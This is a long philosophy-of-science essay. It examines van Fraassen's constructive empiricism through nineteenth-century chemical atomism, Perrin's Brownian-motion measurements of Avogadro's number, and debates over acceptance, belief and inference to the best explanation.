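Kekulé and others added a rule about how many links each kind of atom forms: four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen. Two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom can then form a chain in only two ways, with hydrogen atoms taking up the spare links:

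- Alcohol: CH₃–CH₂–O–H
- Dimethyl ether: CH₃–O–CH₃

Each chain has room for exactly six hydrogen atoms, and no third arrangement obeys the rule. One of the six is attached to the oxygen in alcohol, but none is in the ether. This explains why sodium drives hydrogen out of alcohol but not out of the ether, and why it drives out only a sixth of the hydrogen. The arrangements also explain why hot hydriodic acid, which breaks the link between carbon and oxygen, gives a product with two carbon atoms from alcohol and a product with one carbon atom from the ether.

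A chemist who doubted atoms could still believe that exactly two substances have this composition, that only one of them fizzes with sodium, and that the acid gives different products. She just didn't believe the reason, that tiny bodies are joined in a different order. Merz reports that many eminent chemists of his time still refused to attach "any real meaning" to the links, although Kekulé's benzene theory had brought much practical knowledge about old and new compounds.

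The philosopher Paul Needham argues in *When did atoms begin to do any explanatory work in chemistry?* that nineteenth-century atomic accounts of constant proportions and isomers explained little, and that atoms played no serious part in chemical explanation until about 1900. If he is right, we can't learn from the chemists' doubts whether people can explain things without belief. In *Has Daltonian Atomism Provided Chemistry with Any Explanations?* (2004), he also questions the habit of dismissing atomism's critics as anti-realists who had no interest in explanation.

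Needham's complaint seems fair against Dalton, who more or less assumed that atoms combine in small whole numbers, but it is less convincing for isomers. Nobody in the 1860s could say why carbon forms four links, but anyone who took the rule as given could say why sodium acts on one isomer and not the other. This counts as an explanation by van Fraassen's standard because it favours what happened over the alternatives. Someone who thinks an explanation must also show what holds the atoms together will agree with Needham.

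### What the chemists accepted

For van Fraassen, accepting a theory involves committing to a whole research programme, including "a wager that all relevant phenomena can be accounted for" without giving the theory up. Acceptance also comes in degrees. According to Merz, Kekulé described all the theoretical conceptions of chemistry as mere points of view in his 1861 textbook. Six years later he thought chemistry could not do without atoms. His commitment seems to have grown a good deal, whether or not his belief did.

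By 1873 Johannes Wislicenus had concluded that the lactic acid in sour milk and the lactic acid in muscle have the same structural formula. But only the acid from muscle rotates polarised light, and structural theory allowed just one substance with that formula. Chemists kept using the theory anyway. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel independently proposed that carbon's four bonds point in different directions in space, so two molecules with the same structural formula can be mirror images of each other.

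The episode illustrates an objection by Richard Healey, a philosopher of physics. Scientists accept many of their best theories while knowing that these theories get some observable facts wrong, so accepting a theory cannot require believing that it is empirically adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies. One is that such scientists do not really accept the theory. The better one is that they accept it to a high degree, because they believe that it fits most of the phenomena and are firmly committed to working with it. Van Fraassen says that only unqualified acceptance involves the belief that a theory is empirically adequate.

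The second reply describes the chemists of 1873 well, but it makes van Fraassen's definition describe an ideal that scientists rarely reach. Realists have the same problem, because a theory that is wrong about lactic acid is not true either, so they too have to speak of qualified acceptance and approximate truth.

An agnostic also has to take sides in disputes about things she may not believe in. Kekulé held that an atom can have several centres of attraction. Wilhelm Lossen objected in 1880 that an atom is indivisible and acts only as a whole, and concluded that there are no double links between atoms. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* (2026) points out that accepting a theory includes basing one's research on it, so even a constructive empiricist must grant that disputes about unobservable structures affect the progress of science. A chemist who sided with Lossen would draw different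 formulas and might look for different compounds.

Some chemists excluded the existence of atoms from chemistry but kept asking what atoms were made of, which Görs finds odd. Early in the nineteenth century, William Prout had suggested that all elements are built from hydrogen, which implies that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Jean Servais Stas's precise measurements in the 1860s were evidence against this. Lothar Meyer, one of the discoverers of the periodic table, still thought a single basic material more likely than sixty or more, and suggested that atoms might also contain varying amounts of an ether that had some weight. Wislicenus wrote in 1888 that atoms were more likely composite than simple, and that most chemists agreed.

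Van Fraassen can say that these chemists were speaking from inside the theory. But when Wislicenus calls one view of the atom's interior more probable than another, he seems to be stating an opinion about atoms. Görs counts him among those who said in print that atoms are real. The wider community included believers, doubters and people who did not much care.

### Is acceptance just belief under another name?

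A chemist who believes in atoms and one who says he merely accepts them could draw the same formulas, predict the same isomers and give students the same answers. Simon Blackburn, Paul Horwich and several other philosophers have argued that there would then be no difference between them, because to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and someone who accepts a theory is disposed to behave in the same ways. Paul Teller reached a similar result by arguing that what van Fraassen calls belief is really only acceptance. If any of them is right, constructive empiricism is incoherent, and realism about acceptance is true by definition.

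Dellsén, in *Reconstructed Empiricism*, answers with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's definitions of belief and acceptance. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter. To accept it is to have a policy of treating it as given, and so of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. A defence lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while feeling sure that he is guilty. She can adopt that policy at will, but she cannot easily make herself feel that he is innocent. Meyer's appeal at Lübeck makes sense on these definitions, because he could ask chemists to go on working with atomic weights whatever they felt about atoms.

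Blackburn and Horwich might reply that belief is not a feeling. Even so, the two chemists could behave differently outside the laboratory. If a friend asks what matter is made of, the believer will say atoms, while the other will say he doesn't know. They might also behave differently at work if someone offered them a good chemistry without atoms, since only the believer would think it left something out.

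Cohen's definition preserves the distinction but creates a new difficulty for van Fraassen. Dellsén imagines Alyssa, a deeply religious biologist who uses natural selection in all her explanations and predictions but cannot bring herself to believe any part of it, not even its claims about what people can observe. She accepts the theory in Cohen's sense without believing that it is empirically adequate, so acceptance in that sense does not involve the belief that van Fraassen says it does.

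Van Fraassen could reject Cohen's definition, and an example in *Replies to Healey's Comments Regarding van Fraassen's Positions* (Park 2020) suggests why he might want to. If seismologists predicted an earthquake where van Fraassen lives, he would leave at once, but a policy of treating seismology as given in one's work would not lead anyone to leave home.

Dellsén chooses instead to restate both positions as norms about what scientists should accept:

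- Realist norm: accept a theory only if the available evidence supports its truth.
- Empiricist norm: accept a theory only if the available evidence supports its empirical adequacy.

Dellsén's "reconstructed empiricist" holds that the evidence only has to support a theory's empirical adequacy. Realists agree with this norm but think it too weak. Other considerations, such as simplicity, may still count, and strong moral or practical reasons can override either the empiricist norm or the realist one. Alyssa is no longer a counterexample, because the norm concerns the evidence for the theory rather than her belief in it.

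In 1867 there was good evidence that structural formulas were right about isomers, but the evidence that molecules are chains of tiny bodies was in dispute. It is hard to believe that chemists should have stopped using the formulas until physicists settled the dispute. The empiricist norm allowed them to continue, while the realist norm allowed it only if the evidence already supported the truth of the theory. A realist can say that it did, in the modest sense in which Kekulé believed in chemical atoms, and then both norms allow what the chemists did. So the case favours the empiricist only for someone who thinks the evidence for atoms was still poor.

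After the lactic acid result, though, under even the empiricist norm, chemists should not have accepted the theory as it stood. Dellsén can answer this because he allows people to accept a theory for only some purposes. An astronomer, for example, may use Newtonian mechanics for basic calculations but not for a star's parallax. But he concedes that full acceptance, the kind his norms govern, may be rare in science.

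### Understanding without belief

Dellsén argues in *Understanding without Justification or Belief* that a person can use a theory to understand something without believing the theory or having good grounds to believe it. Elsewhere he ties understanding to a grasp of how to explain or predict things correctly. Someone can have that grasp without believing the theory, as Meyer could use the formulas of alcohol and ether whatever he thought of atoms. Someone can also keep it after losing their grounds for belief. A chemist might come to believe, wrongly, that the laboratory whose analyses she relied on had faked them. She would no longer have good grounds for her account of the two compounds, but she could still work out which one will react with sodium.

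Another reason to separate understanding from belief is that an explanation usually draws on many claims at once. A careful textbook author may have good grounds for each claim in her book and still expect one of them to be wrong, so she does not believe that they are all true. Yet she has to treat them as jointly given to derive anything from them, and treating claims this way fits acceptance better than belief.

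Dellsén gives three examples from science in which understanding is supposed to grow without the justification that knowledge requires. *Understanding and scientific progress* argues that each can be read in two ways, neither of which proves his point. The example of the invented chemist has a similar weakness. One could say that she has kept a skill but no longer understands why the compounds differ, because she has no justification for her answer.

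The case for requiring belief is strongest when people put their understanding into words. Park imagines an anti-realist who says that John is young because his telomeres, the protective ends of his chromosomes, are long, and then adds that he does not believe it. This sounds as strange as a witness saying "I saw the accused robbing the bank, but I don't believe I saw it", an example of Moore's paradox. Park concludes that only people who believe a theory can explain anything with it. In *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, Park (2018) adds that if understanding requires no belief, we cannot infer anything about the world from what we understand, and it becomes unclear what misunderstanding is.

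Moore's paradox shows that a person should not flatly assert what she does not believe. Chemists could avoid the paradox, as Kekulé did, by marking when they spoke as chemists and when as philosophers. His remark about atoms therefore does not have the absurdity of the witness's testimony. Park's point about inference is also overstated, at least against van Fraassen. A chemist who believes only that structural theory is empirically adequate can infer that sodium will release hydrogen from the next bottle of alcohol, but not that the hydrogen came from a link with oxygen.

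So she can do everything with the theory that a believer can, but she has no settled view about why the two compounds differ. She understands the difference if understanding is an ability, but not if it is knowledge of the reason, as Khalifa holds, because knowing something requires believing it. Dellsén's view fits better with how chemists treated one another. They judged Kekulé's grasp of benzene by what he could do with the ring, not by his views on the ultimate nature of atoms.

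### What scientists say when asked

Beebe and Dellsén, in *Scientific Realism in the Wild*, put questions of this kind to 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science (HPS). They recruited people through mailing lists and direct emails between November 2016 and July 2017, and asked how far they agreed with fourteen statements, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Three of the statements matter most here:

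- Truth: our most successful and rigorously tested theories are at least approximately true.
- No belief needed: in their daily business, scientists need not believe that any theory they rely on describes the world literally correctly.
- Usefulness: we should judge theories by how well they help us systematise our experiences and develop technologies, not by how accurately they depict an underlying reality.

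The second and third statements were meant to capture the two halves of van Fraassen's view in plain language. Beebe and Dellsén scored them in reverse, so that a high number always meant a realist answer. Turned back into simple agreement, the averages are:

| Field | Truth | No belief needed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Biology | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
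| Economics | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Psychology | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Sociology | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Anthropology | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| HPS | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

In every field the average respondent thought that the best theories are roughly true and that scientists can do their work without believing that they are. Answers to the first two statements were almost uncorrelated (0.04), as one would expect if van Fraassen is right that a scientific gnostic can be a constructive empiricist. Many of these researchers seem to believe their theories without thinking that their job requires it.

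Beebe and Dellsén conclude that most scientists are anti-realists of some kind, as van Fraassen defines the debate. The data support this better for acceptance than for the aim of science. Average responses to the statement about usefulness are close to the neutral 4, and biologists lean slightly towards realism. That statement also mentions technology and leaves out empirical adequacy, so someone who agrees with it may be an old-fashioned instrumentalist. A realist could also agree with the statement about daily business, since a chemist can do a day's analyses without believing much about atoms.

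Van Fraassen sees a difficulty in using a survey to test a thesis about the aims of science, because we need some idea of what science is before we can decide who counts as a scientist. Beebe and Dellsén answer that it would still count against an account of science if it implied that most scientists were badly mistaken about their own standard of success. That seems reasonable, and it makes the survey a test that constructive empiricism could have failed. *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild* (Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa 2026), a follow-up with 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists, found that what was most central to how scientists think about realism was the claim that the phenomena they study do not depend on our minds, along with the ideas behind the no-miracles argument.

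Van Dyck (2026), in *Defending constructive empiricism*, separates the aim of science from the opinions of scientists in another way. He takes van Fraassen's main positive argument to be that constructive empiricism is the best interpretation of scientific practice. He argues that scientists establish the aim of science collectively, over time, through what they do, while each individual decides what to believe and has to take responsibility for her own policy.

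This suits nineteenth-century chemistry rather well. Dalton, who believed in atoms, and Meyer, who was agnostic, could contribute to the same science because chemists did not have to believe in atoms to take part. It also means that the aim of science can change. If scientists began to treat the existence of atoms as a question for experiments, a realist could argue that finding out whether atoms exist had become part of the aim. Ostwald, Duhem and the physicist Ernst Mach rejected atomism into the twentieth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the remaining opposition among scientists ended only with Jean Perrin's experiments.

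## Perrin's measurements: does the best explanation have to be believed?

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed under his microscope that tiny particles suspended in water never come to rest. They move irregularly, and smaller particles move more vigorously. Brown showed that the particles were not alive. In 1888 the French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy ruled out several other causes. The motion was the same at night in a country cellar as by day beside a busy street, so traffic did not cause it. It also continued when he kept the liquid at an even temperature or cut the light a thousandfold. He thought that water molecules were striking each particle from all sides, and that the blows never quite cancelled out.

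Between about 1908 and 1913 Jean Perrin, a physicist in Paris, used this motion to count molecules. Chemists already knew how heavy molecules are relative to one another, but had only rough estimates of how many there are in a given weight of a substance. They wanted to know Avogadro's number, *N*, the number of molecules in 18 grams of water or 32 grams of oxygen. Realists often cite Perrin's success as proof that scientists can have compelling evidence for things nobody can see.

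### Counting molecules with grains of resin

Perrin needed round grains of a known size. He made them from gamboge, a dried plant resin, and sorted them in a centrifuge. In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, Perrin (1909) describes how he first counted the grains at different heights in a thin layer of liquid. They thinned out towards the top, as the air does above the Earth. How quickly they thin out with height depends on a grain's weight in the liquid and its average energy of motion. Perrin measured the weight and the thinning, then calculated the energy. Assuming that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, he calculated *N* as 7.05 × 10²³.

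Albert Einstein had proposed another method in 1905. A grain changes direction far too often for anyone to measure its speed, so Einstein considered only how far it ends up from where it started. Let *ξ*² be the average squared displacement along one axis in a time *τ*. The derivation has four steps:

1. If the motion is completely irregular, *ξ*² = 2*Dτ*, where *D* measures how fast the grains spread out.
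2. Suppose a constant force *F* pulls on grains of radius *a* in a liquid of viscosity *η*. Each grain drifts at a speed of *F*/(6π*ηa*), by Stokes' law. The grains pile up until as many spread back as the force carries forward. If there are *n* grains per unit volume, then *nF*/(6π*ηa*) = *D* × d*n*/d*x*.
3. If a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, the grains exert a pressure of *nRT*/*N*, as a gas would, where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature. When the force and the pressure balance, *nF* = (*RT*/*N*) × d*n*/d*x*.
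4. Putting the third step into the second gives *D* = *RT*/(6π*ηaN*), and putting that into the first gives *ξ*² = *RTτ*/(3π*ηaN*).

Everything in the last equation except *N* is measurable. Take a grain with a radius of 0.5 micrometres in water at 20°C, which typically drifts 5 micrometres along one axis in 30 seconds:

*N* = *RTτ* ÷ (3π*ηaξ*²) = (8.31 × 293 × 30) ÷ (3π × 0.001 × 0.5×10⁻⁶ × 25×10⁻¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²³

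The modern value of *N* is 6.02 × 10²³. If matter were continuous, with no smallest pieces, *N* would be infinite, and by this formula the grain would not move.

Perrin's student Chaudesaigues marked the positions of gamboge grains every half minute, and Perrin and a colleague, Dabrowski, repeated the work with grains of mastic, another resin. About 3,000 displacements gave a value of 7.15 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number. Perrin also watched much larger grains rotate. Einstein's theory predicted that they would typically turn about 14° in a minute, and Perrin found 14.5°. In November 1909 Einstein wrote to Perrin that he would have thought such a precise study impossible, according to *A Visual History of Perrin's Brownian Motion Curves* (2021).

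The test could easily have gone against Einstein's theory. In 1908 Victor Henri had filmed grains of rubber latex and found displacements almost three times too large for the theory. Perrin recalls that the French physicists who followed the question immediately concluded that Einstein's theory was incomplete or wrong, though they still thought that molecules caused the motion. He writes that he learned from this how far physicists treat theories as instruments of discovery rather than as real demonstrations. That remark is close to van Fraassen's view, but the same memoir ends with a section on "molecular reality".

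### How well did the methods agree?

Near the end of the memoir Perrin lists the values of *N* that he and others had obtained from quite different phenomena:

| Phenomenon | *N* (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Grains: thinning out with height | 7.05 |
| Grains: drift | 7.15 |
| Grains: rotation | 6.5 |
| Viscosity of gases | about 6 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Movement of ions in water | 6 to 15 |
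| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge on droplets that form around ions | 6 to 9 |
| Charge on fine dust | 6.4 |
| Charge carried by alpha particles | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
| Helium that radium gives off | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

The helium method is the easiest to follow. Ernest Rutherford had found that the alpha particles shot out by radium are helium atoms, and that each makes a flash on a suitable screen or a jolt in an electrical instrument. He counted 34 billion a second from a gram of radium. Other researchers measured the volume of helium that builds up. Dividing the number of particles by the volume of helium they produce over the same period gives the number of atoms in a unit volume of gas, without any observation of resin grains.

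The agreement is impressive but less close than its reputation suggests. Several of the methods gave little more than the order of magnitude, and Perrin's preferred value is about 17% too high. The methods are also not all independent, since the three values from radioactivity all use Rutherford's count and a mistake in it would have affected all of them. Still, by 1913 Perrin had thirteen determinations between 6.0 and 7.5, and before these methods existed nobody could have known that experiments on radium and on resin would give even roughly the same number.

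Ostwald, who had attacked atomism at Lübeck, gave up his opposition in 1909. The mathematician Henri Poincaré said in 1912 that he was convinced, but Duhem never accepted atomism. When Perrin received the Nobel Prize in 1926, the presentation speech credited him with ending the long struggle over whether molecules exist.

### Would it be a coincidence?

Wesley Salmon used this episode to argue for realism in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). If two students hand in the same essay, a teacher infers that they copied from one source, because writing the same words independently would be too great a coincidence. Salmon reasoned about Perrin's list in the same way. If there are no atoms or molecules, a jiggling grain and a decaying lump of radium have nothing to do with each other, and the agreement between the experiments is an astonishing coincidence. If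 there are, the experiments count the same kind of thing, and their results agree because atoms are their common cause.

The no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975, applies the same thought to the success of science as a whole. Van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* with a comparison from Darwin. Mice run from cats because mice that didn't run failed to survive, so there is no need to explain their running by saying that the mouse correctly sees the cat as its enemy. Scientific theories, similarly, are born into "a jungle red in tooth and claw", and scientists keep only those that fit the observable regularities. It is therefore no miracle that current theories succeed.

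Realists usually answer that selection explains why scientists now hold successful theories, but not what makes the kinetic theory succeed. Peter Lipton, a philosopher who wrote a well-known defence of inference to the best explanation, illustrated the difference with an imaginary club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but to explain why Arthur, one of the members, has it, we need to know about his genes.

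Perrin's case makes the realist's answer more pressing. Nineteenth-century physicists kept the kinetic theory because it worked for gases. This does not explain why a number they had estimated from the viscosity of gases turned up again in the decay of radium, which nobody had discovered when they selected the theory. Van Fraassen can say that the surviving theories latched on to real regularities, which go on holding. But the realist wanted to know why *this* regularity holds, and the survival reply does not explain that. To stop there, van Fraassen must also claim that some regularities need no explanation.

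The agnostic can at least state the regularity without mentioning molecules, as Perrin himself pointed out. One formula gives *N* in terms of the drift of resin grains, and another gives it in terms of the radiation from a hot body. Setting the two equal eliminates *N* and leaves an equation in which every quantity is measurable. An agnostic can believe all such equations. But Perrin drew the opposite conclusion, writing that the discovery of these connections is the point at which the underlying molecular reality enters scientific awareness. It is also hard to imagine anyone looking for a link between drifting grains and radiation without already thinking about molecules.

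### Van Fraassen's rival reading

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) thinks that realists misdescribe Perrin's work when they present it as a search for evidence that atoms exist. In his view, Perrin instead finished the job of making the kinetic theory fully testable.

Van Fraassen starts from two requirements that the mathematician Hermann Weyl placed on theories. Measurements must be able to determine, under some conditions, the value of every quantity that matters in the theory, and different ways of determining it must agree. Van Fraassen calls a theory that meets both requirements "empirically grounded". Dalton's theory did not meet both. It involved combining weights, the make-up of molecules and the relative weights of atoms, and any two of these would give the third, but chemists could measure only the combining weights. Later chemists and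 physicists added hypotheses that let measurements determine more of the quantities. By Perrin's time, measuring any one of the quantities still missing would settle the rest.

On this reading, many earlier doubts about atoms were complaints about grounding. Dumas wanted to strike the word "atom" from chemistry after his measurements of vapour densities gave inconsistent atomic weights. The kinetic theory had a similar problem. For a gas of hard, smooth spheres, it implied that the specific heat at constant pressure is 1.67 times that at constant volume, but experiments gave 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, said in 1860 that this "overturns the whole hypothesis". Van Fraassen adds that Ostwald's rival programme, which tried to base physics on energy, also had unobservable quantities, so the dispute was not about whether to allow them.

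Perrin's measurements relied on the theory they were supposed to support. He had to assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and he admitted that nobody could assert this without hesitation. Van Fraassen answers the charge of circularity by adapting a condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour, which requires that the same measurements could have contradicted the theory. Suppose the theory is that pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. A gas with pressure 2, volume 3 and temperature 30 gives a constant of 0.2. If the pressure is later 3 and the volume 1, the temperature has to be 15. A reading of 11 would give a constant of 0.27 and refute the theory, even though the theory was used to calculate the constant. Perrin's different values of *N* could have conflicted in the same way.

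Van Fraassen had treated Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge similarly in 1980. Millikan watched charged oil drops between two metal plates and compared how they moved with the electric field on and off. The charge on a drop was always a whole multiple of the same small amount, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Van Fraassen described Millikan as "filling in a value" that the theory had left open, and called experimentation "the continuation of theory construction by other means". A realist would say instead that Millikan had discovered a fact about electrons.

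Millikan's and Perrin's results are consistent. It takes about 96,500 coulombs to release one gram of hydrogen from an acid. If each hydrogen ion carries one unit of charge, the number of ions is 96,500 ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹), or 6.0 × 10²³, which is Avogadro's number again. Van Fraassen would say that the values Millikan and Perrin filled in had to agree if the theory was to be any good.

That is true, but grounding describes the test that the theory passed and leaves open why it passed, which is what Salmon was asking. Scientists can demand that different measurements of a quantity agree, but they cannot make them agree, since the results are, as van Fraassen himself says, "up to nature". A crossword solver also fills in blanks, and when the down clues agree with the across clues she takes it as a sign that her answers are right.

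Penelope Maddy objects that the reading does not fit the scientists' change of mind. She thinks they had long regarded atomic theory as adequate to the phenomena, and Perrin's work raised it to a new status. Van Fraassen replies that they could not have thought it adequate, because it had trouble with specific heats, and that no evidence could establish adequacy to all phenomena everywhere. He is right about the history, but Maddy's main point does not depend on it, since Ostwald and Poincaré did say that they now accepted the existence of atoms. Van Fraassen warns that scientists rarely distinguish between "there are atoms" and "atomic theory is the way forward for physics". That may be so, but Poincaré, who had written a good deal of philosophy of science, knew the difference.

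Van Fraassen also argues that Perrin cannot have shown his theory to be true, because his models treated molecules as hard elastic spheres, and physicists already had good reason to think that they are not. This is a fair objection to believing the whole theory, but a weaker one to a modest realist, who believes only that water consists of separate molecules, about 6 × 10²³ of them in 18 grams. Einstein's formula includes the size of the grain but not the shape of a molecule. Van Fraassen thinks that the claim that matter has an atomic structure is too thin to test by itself. Yet this is what most people concluded from Perrin's work, and if water were a continuous fluid, there would have been no finite *N* for the methods to agree on.

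He grants that one can still read the results as evidence for molecules, as realists do, though he finds it "rather a strange reading". His account shows how an empiricist can value Perrin's work as highly as a realist does, but not that Ostwald was wrong to be persuaded.

### Against inference to the best explanation

Salmon's and Putnam's arguments seem to rely on inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe the best available explanation of the evidence. Van Fraassen gives several arguments against this rule.

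Van Fraassen argues that scientists' behaviour does not show that they follow the realist's rule, which is to believe that the best explanation is true. Suppose someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at night, her cheese disappears, and she infers that there is a mouse. She may be following the realist's rule, or a more cautious one, which is to believe that the best explanation is right about everything observable. Both rules lead her to believe in the mouse, because a mouse is observable. The rules differ only for unobservable things like atoms, so everyday examples cannot show which one people follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that van Fraassen does not endorse the cautious rule either, and only points out that it fits scientists' behaviour equally well.

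This argument succeeds against anyone who says that we all already use the realist's rule. But it would be odd if explanatory merit were a sign of truth about mice but not about things humans can't see, and someone who follows the cautious rule has to explain the difference.

### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen adds that the best explanation we have may be the best of a bad lot. Scientists can compare only the explanations someone has thought of, and if those are all false, the best one is false too. To believe the best one, we must already think that the true explanation is more likely than not to be among them, and comparing them cannot establish that.

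Lipton replied that van Fraassen cannot grant that scientists are good at ranking theories and then deny that they are good at thinking of true ones. To rank theories well, scientists have to rely on background theories, as Perrin relied on Stokes' law. If those background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. But scientists chose the background theories from earlier candidates, so if current rankings are reliable, something close to the truth must have been among those candidates. The argument works against anyone who says that scientists are good at ranking theories but bad at thinking of true ones. Van Fraassen can avoid it by granting only that they are good at picking theories that fit the observable facts, since the background theories then need to be right only about those facts.

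A realist can also choose a claim whose alternatives are easy to survey. Perrin says that after Gouy's work nobody could imagine any other cause for the motion of the grains, and van Fraassen would treat that as a fact about physicists' imaginations. But water either consists of separate particles or it doesn't, whatever physicists can imagine. The second option, however, includes many possible theories, some of which nobody has formulated, so nobody can calculate how likely Perrin's results would be if it were true. The bad-lot argument defeats the general rule of believing the best available explanation, because that explanation may not be good enough. The argument is weaker against belief in molecules, because anyone who resists that belief has to suppose that an unknown theory without molecules would also yield the same number from a dozen kinds of experiment.

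### A bonus for good explanations

Some philosophers prefer a softer rule than believing the best explanation. They say we should give it some extra probability because it explains well. Van Fraassen argued that this is incoherent, using a betting argument he had learnt from the philosopher David Lewis.

Suppose a drawer holds three coins. One lands heads a quarter of the time, one half the time and one three quarters of the time. Ann takes a coin at random and tosses it once. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, has her multiply each coin's starting probability by its chance of landing heads, and then scale the results so that they add up to one. Ann adds a bonus of 1/8 to the coin that best explains the result before she scales them. If the toss is heads, she gets these figures:

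| Coin's chance of heads | Start | Start × chance | Bayes' rule | With Ann's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Ann announces her rule in advance. Before the toss, a bookmaker who knows no more about the coin than she does offers to buy a ticket from her for £50. The ticket pays £100 if the coin is the one that favours heads, and the sale is cancelled if the coin lands tails. She considers the price fair because, by her present probabilities, if the coin lands heads, there is an even chance that it is the one that favours heads. She also bets £5 on heads at even odds. If the coin lands heads, her rule makes the ticket worth £60 to her, so she is willing to buy it back at that price.

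| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket before the toss | +£50 | sale off |
| Buys it back after the toss | −£60 | no purchase |
| Side bet on heads | +£5 | −£5 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

Ann loses £5 whatever happens, and she thought every deal was fair when she made it. The argument shows that she values the same ticket, in the same circumstances, at both £50 and £60, whether or not she ever meets such a bookmaker.

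It depends on her having a rule. If she had decided how much the explanation impressed her only after the toss, the bookmaker would not have known before it whether to buy or sell. Van Fraassen's view of rationality allows her to decide that way, but he objects to the idea that explanatory merit *obliges* people to raise their probabilities by some rule.

### Can explanation do without the bonus?

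Lipton and Samir Okasha replied that good explanations need no bonus because Bayes' rule already favours them. Okasha's example is a doctor deciding whether a child has pulled a muscle or torn a ligament. She thinks a torn ligament is the better explanation because young children rarely pull muscles and because it would be expected to produce these symptoms. The first reason is about the starting probabilities and the second is about how likely each injury makes the evidence, and Bayes' rule uses both. In Ann's case, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.33 to 0.50 without any bonus.

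Jonathan Weisberg went further and suggested requiring people to set their starting probabilities so that the better explanation always ends up more probable. This is also coherent, but it moves the dispute to the starting probabilities, and van Fraassen sees no reason why everyone must favour explanatory theories before seeing the evidence.

Igor Douven has defended the bonus itself. In the abstract of *Inference to the Best Explanation is Coherent*, Douven (1998) promises a strategy that lets us infer to the best explanation "free of charge". Pettigrew (2021) explains the strategy in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*: we choose different starting probabilities, so that Bayes' rule gives the same figures as the bonus would have. Pettigrew objects that these starting probabilities conflict with the known chances. In Ann's case, she would have to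 start out thinking that the coin that lands heads 75% of the time has an 82% probability of landing heads.

Douven also argues that a rule with a bonus may be worth the risk of a sure loss if it leads to the truth faster. He simulated an urn of ten balls, each either violet or green, with eleven hypotheses about how many were violet. For each hypothesis, he ran 1,000 sequences of 500 draws, replacing the ball after each draw. He recorded when each rule first gave the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9. For every possible mixture, this was most likely to happen at an earlier draw with the bonus than with Bayes' rule. The same was true when he required the probability to stay above 0.9.

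Pettigrew answers that a terrible rule can do even better on this measure. Someone could wait for ten draws, then become certain that the urn matches them exactly and never change her mind. If she is ever right, she is right at the tenth draw. He also cites Peter M. Brown's theorem that anyone, judging by her own starting probabilities, should expect Bayes' rule to guide her decisions at least as well as any other rule. Douven objects that we care how well a rule actually does, not how well we expect it to do. Pettigrew replies that the expected result is our best guide, as when we choose a painkiller.

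The coin example suggests when each of them is right. If many people repeat Ann's experiment and we look only at those who get heads, half of them will be holding the coin that favours heads. Ann's 0.60 is therefore too high, and Bayes' rule gives the correct figure. If somebody had filled the drawer mostly with biased coins without telling her, the bonus could bring her closer to the truth by making up for a bad starting point, but she would do better still to correct the starting point. According to Douven, in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, there is growing evidence that people revise their beliefs by a rule close to Ann's, but that does not make the rule a good one.

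So the incoherence argument holds up against a fixed bonus but not against using explanation to judge how probable things are in the first place. Salmon's argument needs no bonus. Suppose a sceptic in 1900 considers three possibilities: that there are molecules, that there are none but everything observable happens just as if there were, and that observable things do not behave in that way at all. She gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. Perrin's agreement is practically certain on either of the first two, and she gives it one chance in a thousand on the third. Bayes' rule then gives:

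| | Before Perrin | After Perrin |
|---|---|---|
| There are molecules | 10% | 49.8% |
| No molecules, but everything observable is as if there were | 10% | 49.8% |
| Neither | 80% | 0.4% |

Her confidence that molecular theory is right about everything observable has gone from 20% to over 99%, and an empiricist can welcome that change. But the ratio of her confidence in molecules to her confidence in "as if" molecules is the same as before, and no further measurement could change it, because the two stories agree about every possible result. Most realists would have given the "as if" story almost no probability to begin with, since it does not explain why Perrin's measurements agree. Van Fraassen does not think they are irrational to do so, but he denies that a scientist who gives the two stories equal weight has made a mistake.

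Norton thinks this even-handedness comes from a much deeper scepticism about whether we can learn anything from experience by induction. Van Fraassen later wrote that he does not believe there is such a thing as induction. If there is none, Perrin's results do not oblige anyone to believe even that the next grain of resin will drift as the last one did, and the sceptic's 99% is as optional as a realist's belief in molecules.

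## Microscopes and the limits of the observable

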